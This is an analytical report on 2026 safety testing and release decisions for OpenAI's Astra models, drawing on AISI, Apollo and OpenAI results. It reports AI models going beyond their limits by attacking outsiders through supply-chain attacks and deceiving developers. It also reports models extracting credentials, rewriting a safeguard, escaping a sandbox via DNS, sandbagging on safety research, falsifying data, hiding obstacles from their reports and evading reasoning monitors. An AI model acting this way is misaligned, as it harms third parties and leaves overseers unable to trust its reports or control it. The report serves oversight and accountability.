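OpenAI based a new test on the intrusion. It took the hardest ExploitGym exercises and planted a second answer in nearby infrastructure, which the model could reach only by attacking a system outside its task. With safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra did so in none of its runs, and it solved the assigned exercise legitimately in 1.3% of them.

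OpenAI reported that it did not build training exercises to copy this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It wrote two more tests after Astra finished training. In one, an automatic reviewer has just blocked a command as unsafe. In the other, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Both are held-out tests as this report uses the term, and Astra did much better than Sol on each.

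The company also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Some of Astra's 34 cases were still quite like the conduct behind the July intrusion. For example, Astra extracted a credential it was not authorised to use, and it rewrote a safeguard that had blocked it. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

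### AISI's opposite result

The same system card summarizes tests by AISI, which had its own reason to worry about agents that attack outsiders because Mythos 5 had done so in an AISI evaluation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28.

AISI built a simulation of that kind of situation. The model is working on a difficult hacking exercise, its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The instructions list the networks in scope, which do not include the public internet. Other AI models simulate the outside world, so nothing the tested model does can hurt anyone. AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see how the model itself tends to behave.

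In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked outsiders. It tried to slip malicious code into open-source software that the target might use (a supply-chain attack), and sometimes invented identities to deceive the software's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outsiders in 2 of 500 runs.

UK AISI published a fuller account on September 28, according to its blog. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran each of 100 scenarios five times. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, Sol in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios, in none. The true rates may be higher, because some runs ended while the model was still stuck at an earlier step. AISI had made the simulation more realistic after its early tests, which may explain some of the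 rise from 12% to 29%, so the rise doesn't mean that Astra got worse.

The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these tests and on one by Apollo Research.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target during a hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a barrier at work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
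| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders | AISI | 6% | 29% |

Astra appears far better behaved than Sol in the first four rows, but worse in the last row, which comes from a test that OpenAI did not design.

The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the results fit "whack-a-mole" training, which removes the faults a developer has noticed but leaves the underlying problem. One piece of its evidence is wrong, or at least inconsistent with the system card. The post says minor misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks was almost exactly as common in Astra as in Sol, but the card puts it at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. The AISI result supports the argument better, because the model often misbehaved when a familiar opportunity to do so appeared in an unfamiliar setting.

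Differences in ability could also explain part of the reversal. AISI measured how far each model got, so a model that was inclined to attack an outside project but lacked the skill could still score low. Sol's 6% may therefore understate its inclination to attack. Astra might be no more inclined to attack than Sol, but its rate would still be 29%.

Vague instructions were part of the problem. On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs on the same ten scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The simulation always returned the same automatic message, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated that message as permission, sometimes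 after noting that no human had written it. A real supervisor could have refused, so asking still has some value.

### Whether Astra thought the attacks were real

Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes found real mistakes in the simulation. A model's awareness that it is being tested is usually a reason to doubt a good result, but here it could make a bad result less worrying, because a model that attacks only what it correctly recognises as fake might be harmless in real use. AISI conceded in the system card that if Astra was doing this, the results would be notably weaker evidence about real situations.

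AISI replied that models can be wrong about whether their surroundings are simulated. In earlier security incidents, other developers' models had described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then attacked real systems. In the fuller report, Souly and colleagues accepted that awareness of the simulation may have driven some of Astra's behaviour but still found the behaviour concerning. Astra sometimes reasoned that the developer it was dealing with was a real person, or that it should treat the effects of its actions as real. Astra also claimed to have found errors in the simulation, but AISI checked and could not find them.

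Some invented figures show why occasional mistakes matter. Suppose Astra attacks in half of the situations it believes are fake and never in those it believes are real. If it mistakes 1 real situation in 1,000 for a fake one, it will attack real targets about once in every 2,000 difficult hacking tasks. If customers ran 10,000 such tasks, that would mean about five attacks on outsiders. The excuse that Astra believed the situation was fake lowers the estimate a great deal, but five attacks would still be far too many for a model this skilled.

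The same doubt affects OpenAI's good results. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is reassuring. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

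### The intrusion under the five questions

After the intrusion, OpenAI changed its training schedule, the isolation of its research systems, its monitoring and the checks before staff could use a model. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the "Critical" finding required strict security from August 7. The requirement to monitor less capable models has no obvious cause other than the intrusion, and the two-week pause probably would not have happened without it. The intrusion may have contributed less to Astra's better alignment, since OpenAI called that the culmination of several long-running projects.

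The planted-target test and the two tests written after training are good evidence that the repair worked in situations close to the original one. But AISI's test suggests that the repair did not address the whole cause, because Astra still sometimes attacked somebody who had nothing to do with the exercise when it got stuck on a hard one.

Outsiders were more involved than in any earlier OpenAI case described here. METR and Redwood Research investigated the alignment failures behind the intrusion and published their own report, while AISI and Apollo tested Astra. The new alignment test could keep a model away from most staff, so it works partly like a threshold, but the system card gives no passing score. OpenAI acted on this warning, but its fix was incomplete, and it had evidence of that before it released the model.

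### AISI's findings under the five questions

Changes made because of AISI's results are much harder to find. The customer monitor could catch the kind of attack AISI saw, but OpenAI had already ordered similar monitoring for internal use on August 7, and it attributed the customer version to its experience running Astra internally. The limits on advanced security work followed from the "Critical" rating. OpenAI did not report retraining Astra or postponing its release in response to AISI's results, so there was no fix for anyone to test. It had not set a rate of unauthorised attacks that would block the release.

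OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing Astra. AISI had turned off filters that ordinary customers cannot disable, the attacks almost stopped when the instructions were clear, and Astra may have detected that the targets were fake. In a separate check after the July intrusion, OpenAI had found that the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

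That check suggests that OpenAI should have run AISI's scenarios with the normal safeguards on. If Astra had attacked in none of 500 runs, the rule of three would have put the true rate below about 0.6%, and OpenAI could have claimed with some justification that its safeguards dealt with the problem. Neither the system card nor AISI's report contains such a result. OpenAI would have needed a separate test for users with Daybreak Blue, because their safeguards are looser.

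OpenAI published the findings in the system card on release day, but was less forthcoming in the launch announcement, which more people were likely to read. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that the announcement reported Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, but omitted the independent results that pointed the other way. On September 9, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere. The revision made the claims more accurate but did not change the model.

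On this evidence, the release would probably have been much the same without AISI's warning, although safeguards that OpenAI had added for other reasons gave the public some protection.

### A model whose reasoning is harder to check

Much of that protection depends on the monitor being able to tell what a model is thinking from its written reasoning, and Astra made this harder. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model with that much control over its reasoning may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

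The weakness was greatest for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Sandbagging leaves little trace in a model's actions because a deliberately poor answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Destructive acts were easier to detect. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack.

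Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" by the trend. A review of the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "exactly the scary combination" for a model to misbehave less often while getting better at hiding misbehaviour. OpenAI answered that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra's inclinations were better than Sol's. It also promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the card does not specify that limit.

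### Covert underperformance on safety research

On August 20, two weeks before the release, OpenAI noticed Astra covertly underperforming on safety research. This gave it a reason to doubt that Astra would sandbag only on request. OpenAI published an account of the behavior on November 4, 62 days after the release.

This fault matters more than it appears to, because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a model quietly does worse work on safety than on other research, its developer will have weaker safeguards than it believes, and may blame poor results on the difficulty of the subject.

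Investigators can look for the problem as OpenAI did, by pairing safety tasks with other tasks that demand similar skills. A difference in results is then harder to explain by difficulty alone. It still does not prove intent, because the model may have had less practice at one kind of work, or the paired tasks may be less alike than they seem.

Small gaps in performance also take many tasks to confirm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds at 60% of ordinary research tasks and 50% of matched safety tasks. Testers would need nearly 400 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Research tasks can take hours to run and longer to grade, so OpenAI may well have had only a suspicion on September 3. The date of the first observation also does not show how many people knew of it.

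OpenAI's September documents don't link this observation to any change in the model, its safeguards, its users or its release date. The system card's experiments on covert underperformance all began with an instruction to underperform, and its revision log, which runs to September 29, records no addition about what staff noticed in August. OpenAI announced no fix that could be retested, and it had set no limit on such behaviour that could have stopped the release.

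The outside tests were inconclusive. AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging safety research in a simulated AI company, and OpenAI published that result on release day. However, a test for sabotage may miss work that is merely worse than it should be. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of its research task and sometimes repeated the falsehood when questioned. Apollo found no falsification in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would do.

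Judging by the record available at release, OpenAI absorbed this warning. That conclusion is less certain than the one about AISI's findings, because it is unclear how firm the evidence was by September 3. But OpenAI had disclosed an uncertain finding the month before. On August 7, it told the public that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, one day after reaching that conclusion and well before confirming it. A similar statement about safety research would have let customers who used Astra for that work check its results from the first day.

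## GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: a cancelled release and its successor

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, but that its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. By cancelling the release, OpenAI kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode to let deception and unreliability block a launch.

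Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessors, particularly about its own work, and did not tell people about actions it had taken or failed to take (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Jain also said it went beyond what users had asked for without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These faults are worse together, because a user who isn't told about an unauthorised action cannot reverse it.

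### What OpenAI disclosed about the tests

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI did not publish the bar or the model's scores. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but added in the same piece that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

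OpenAI's system cards contain one clue about the tests. The September 3 card for GPT-6 Astra had a section on "Coding Deception". The card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published nine days after the cancellation, has a section called "Blocker Deception" instead. Blocker deception is when an agent doesn't mention an obstacle that stopped it from finishing its task. OpenAI may have written this test because of what it found in GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may have renamed an old one.

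Jain also explained that the faults are hard to remove because OpenAI has to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". A coding agent that gets an "access denied" message can stop and ask, look for a permitted route, or get round the barrier. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages persistence, and it encourages forbidden routes as well as permitted ones unless the graders can tell them apart. But training that punishes every detour may produce an agent that gives up at the first error.

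### Whether staff kept using the model

OpenAI has not made clear whether its employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the cancellation. Jain told reporters that the company wanted its models to be safe both internally and when released. This suggests that OpenAI considered internal use, but not that the company stopped it.

Staff had probably used GPT-6.1 Astra to some extent, since OpenAI normally tries its models on real work before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that could block a model from internal use. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed that test, the test missed or allowed faults serious enough that OpenAI later cancelled the launch. If it failed, the new check worked, and OpenAI would have had good reason to announce it.

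A cancelled model can still do damage inside a company, where it may have access to source code and internal messages. Outside rules are also weaker there. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### The September pause

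When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a different reason. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that on September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information sent questions to an outside chatbot. It did this by exploiting a flaw in the set-up of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

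The pause lasted until October 1. OpenAI used it to find the cause and add two independent layers of blocking, so that one mistake could no longer let a model out. The pause was therefore a response to a containment failure, like the August pause after the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI does not connect it with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in its account. Counting the pause and the cancellation as two responses to one warning would overstate how strongly OpenAI reacted to it.

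In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room alone would have saved little time on September 20, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. A more relevant change is that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Publicity, a weak product, or a real sacrifice

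When a company calls its own product dangerous, some people suspect it of advertising. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected critics to claim that OpenAI had cancelled the launch to excite investors and the public. He answered that many people in the field sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which OpenAI must have noticed. OpenAI also had little to gain from announcing that its model misreported its own work, whereas calling the model too powerful to release might have been good publicity.

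It is harder to rule out that GPT-6.1 Astra was a disappointing product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so if the new version was barely better, OpenAI would have lost little by cancelling it and could have used safety as a respectable excuse. OpenAI did not publish the model's capability results, which would help settle the matter. It also had other GPT-6.1 models to sell. Its newsroom page, *Safety*, links to GPT-6.1 Sol and to a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra dated October 26.

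Commercial motives also make the decision harder to interpret, because they gave OpenAI reasons both to cancel and to release. A coding agent that hides its failures is a defective product as well as a misaligned one, so a company that cared only about sales might withhold it too. But a model that oversteps its instructions to finish a job may be popular, at least until something goes wrong.

The cancellation did hurt OpenAI. OpenAI announced it the day before DevDay, its conference for developers, and Jackson reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, between 17 and 47 days later than an October launch would have been. That delay is significant when rivals release models every few weeks, but abandoning a model altogether would have been much worse. OpenAI also planned to reuse the base model, which comes from the long initial training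 that later training builds on, so it kept most of its investment.

These doubts weaken the evidence, but it still has some value. In the invented figures used earlier, withdrawing a model raised confidence that the developer had heeded the warning from 50% to 91%, assuming that only 3% of developers that ignore a warning would withdraw a model. If the true share is 10%, because developers also cancel weak products and cite safety as the reason, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 3 and confidence rises only to 75%.

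### A decision for one company

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right call but objected that it should not have been the one to decide. He pointed out that a company has financial reasons to release its best model, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong incentives to push past safety concerns to catch up. He wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Barez also called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis, a lecturer at Sheffield, wanted enforceable rules written by governments rather than companies.

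A reader replied to Jackson that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. That fairly describes current law in most places, but it does not answer Jackson's point. A regulator could have the power to block a release while the company kept its power to withhold one, and the two checks would catch different mistakes.

OpenAI partly agrees with its critics. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company asked for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. In a later post, its leaders proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing agreed limits, but left open where those limits should be. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they acknowledged that OpenAI's pause had hurt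 it competitively and argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

This does not weaken the case that OpenAI heeded the warning, but it is a reason not to rely on OpenAI or another company to heed the next one.

### Judging the cancellation

The change of plan is unusually clear, because OpenAI had a launch month and two products in mind and then released nothing. OpenAI said it cancelled the release because of the findings. No other known reason explains the decision as well, though a weak product is another possibility. Withholding the model also protected the public from both faults, even if their cause was poorly understood.

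OpenAI reported no outside test of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the evidence against the model is the company's own. The lack of outside testing matters less than usual here, because a developer has little reason to invent faults in a model it is about to sell. The result stopped the release, but outsiders cannot tell whether Jain's "bar" was a threshold that OpenAI set in advance or a judgement it made after seeing the scores. If it was a judgement, OpenAI could judge a similar result differently next time.

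On this evidence OpenAI heeded the warning. Whether it also repaired the faults depends on the model that it released instead.

### The two faults in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI told reporters that it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next Astra model, is presumably one of these versions. The plan makes sense if the faults came from later training, when rewards shape how an agent pursues its tasks, but a fault in the base model could recur in each new version.

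OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public cannot compare the two models' scores directly. The table compares Jain's description of the cancelled model with what OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra, compared with earlier models | GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond what users authorised | Worse | Fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks |
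| Reporting its own work | Worse | Omitted known obstacles more often in two tests |
| Signs of recognising a test | No result published | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | No result published | Better at it in some tests |

GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. The improvement in the workplace tasks suggests that OpenAI made progress on overreach, but the new model was less honest about its own work than the model already on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle that the models failed to mention.

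*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. Owen noted that the headline did not name the comparison model, but it was probably GPT-6 Astra. How serious a doubling is depends on the starting rate. An increase from 1% to 2% would be a nuisance, while one from 30% to 60% would make the model's reports nearly useless.

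The two results may be connected. An agent that no longer forces its way past obstacles will leave more tasks unfinished, so it has more failures to report or conceal. Suppose the old model gets past the obstacle in 30 of 100 blocked tasks, stops in the other 70, and hides the reason in 10% of those 70. It produces 7 misleading reports. A new model that always stopped and hid the reason at the same 10% rate would produce 10. On these figures, better restraint could explain some increase in misleading reports, but for the number to double, the model would also have to hide the reason at a higher rate when it stopped.

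### Whether an instruction is a fix

OpenAI responded to the omissions by adding instructions to Codex and reported that the instructions substantially reduce them. The model receives such instructions with every task, like a system prompt, and they do not change its training.

Instructions can be surprisingly effective. In AISI's simulation, adding one line about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders. If an instruction makes a model mention a missing file, the model could already notice and report it, and its default behaviour was at fault. A company can also write and test an instruction in a day, then give it to every Codex user at once.

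However, an instruction only works where someone has included it. Customers who build GPT-6.2 Astra into their own software write their own instructions and may not know about the problem. Suppose GPT-6 Astra hid the obstacle in 10% of blocked tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra hides it in 20% without the Codex instructions and 5% with them. Codex users would be better off than before, but if a third of all blocked tasks took place outside Codex without such instructions, the overall rate would still be 10%, the same as with the older model.

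Instructions also don't fully stop the behaviour. Claude Opus 4, for example, sometimes resorted to blackmail despite an explicit prohibition. Instructions are least reliable when a model is deliberately hiding something, since it could disobey this instruction too. OpenAI's tests do not suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hidden plan, and a reminder would work better on a model that is merely careless about reporting.

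The Codex instructions are therefore a safeguard. Like the cooler fuel recommended after the TWA explosion, they are a sensible interim measure that doesn't fix the cause. OpenAI still deserves credit for them, since adding a relevant safeguard counts as heeding a warning. To show that it had done more, OpenAI would need to test the model in new situations without the instructions and find that it reported obstacles more reliably. Barez made the same point about GPT-6.1 Astra when he asked for evidence that any improvement "holds beyond those tests".

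### Good scores from a more suspicious model

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. As with Muse Spark, this casts more doubt on the good results than on the bad ones. Improper actions may have fallen partly because the model behaved better when it recognised a test. The omissions are harder to dismiss, because the model left out obstacles despite being more alert to tests.

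Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, took similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that GPT-6 Astra suspects 20% of tests are tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 10% of the ones it takes to be real. It would then misbehave in 8.2% of tests overall. If GPT-6.2 Astra suspects 50% of tests, still misbehaves in 1% of those, and gets the same overall score, it must misbehave in about 15% of the ones it takes to be real. The overall scores cannot show whether anything like this happened, because they don't measure how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

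Monitoring is supposed to catch what the tests miss, but in some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had no apparent plan to fix this. He accepted that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions could, for now, still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But a monitor that watches for dangerous actions may have little to detect when a model leaves something out of its report.

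GPT-6.2 Astra received some outside scrutiny before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes findings by AISI, which Mowshowitz discussed under the heading "Misaligned!". These findings were unfavourable, as were the results of AISI's earlier attack simulations with GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's workplace scores alone.

OpenAI responded within a week to a finding from another outside tester, SecureBio, which studies biological risks. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, without the usual external filters, that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. An updated variant refused every request on that task,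 and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch.

That finding concerned misuse. Because the retest used the same task, we can't tell from it how well the new refusals extend to other requests. The full product, with its filters on, had refused throughout. Still, in less than three weeks, an outside tester reported a fault, received a changed version, and confirmed the change before release. OpenAI has published no comparable outside retest for the omitted obstacles.

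### Release reviews and who can check them

The day after the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI described its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from research to staff use and again before public release. Before staff can use the model outside a sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily the company can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and others replay past Codex sessions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, looks again at the alerts that the monitor raised during staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

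OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the process that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The process is more demanding than the one OpenAI used to approve GPT-4o in 2025, which had no agreed way to take testers' doubts into account.

Safety cases, which are also used in aviation and nuclear power, are meant to make these reviews more rigorous. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough, not just that nobody has found a disqualifying fault. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a good safety case would have to explain why the omissions are tolerable for customers who do not use Codex. On September 28, the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training but called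 them an "aspirational north star", since AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft. In its November account, OpenAI presented the guidelines as part of its approach to risk, but a safety case is a weak check if its readers are unwilling to reject it.

Those readers are mostly inside OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's safety committee still has oversight. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but if colleagues disagree, the advisory group decides.

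*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four organisations that will assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangement includes a secure place to work on site, a procedure for disputes, and rules on publication. These assessors could, in principle, check whether a release review was honest or whether OpenAI set a threshold before the scores came in. It is less certain how much they could tell the public. Anthropic, for example, redacted the most informative evidence from METR's report. OpenAI announced the programme a day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, too late for the assessors to have much influence on that launch.

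### Judging the later release

OpenAI changed the model's behaviour, the instructions in Codex, and the pre-release reviews between the cancelled model and its successor. It would have trained another Astra model even without the warning, and it developed much of the review process in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. But the Codex instructions address the omissions so directly that OpenAI probably would not have added them without the warning.

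The evidence suggests that OpenAI partly fixed overreach, though the rise in evaluation awareness and AISI's findings make this less certain. OpenAI contained misreporting in one product but released a model that was more prone to it than GPT-6 Astra. It also disclosed that evaluation awareness had risen and that the model was better able to evade monitors, but it reported no change to address either finding. As far as the public record shows, it accepted both and released the model anyway.

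OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its work, then seven weeks later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had got worse at reporting obstacles. There are several possible reasons for the different decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far more deceptive, or its deception may have been unacceptable only in combination with its overreach. The Codex instructions may have reduced the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra to an acceptable level, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard for release. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the tests it used for GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the score that either model needed for release.
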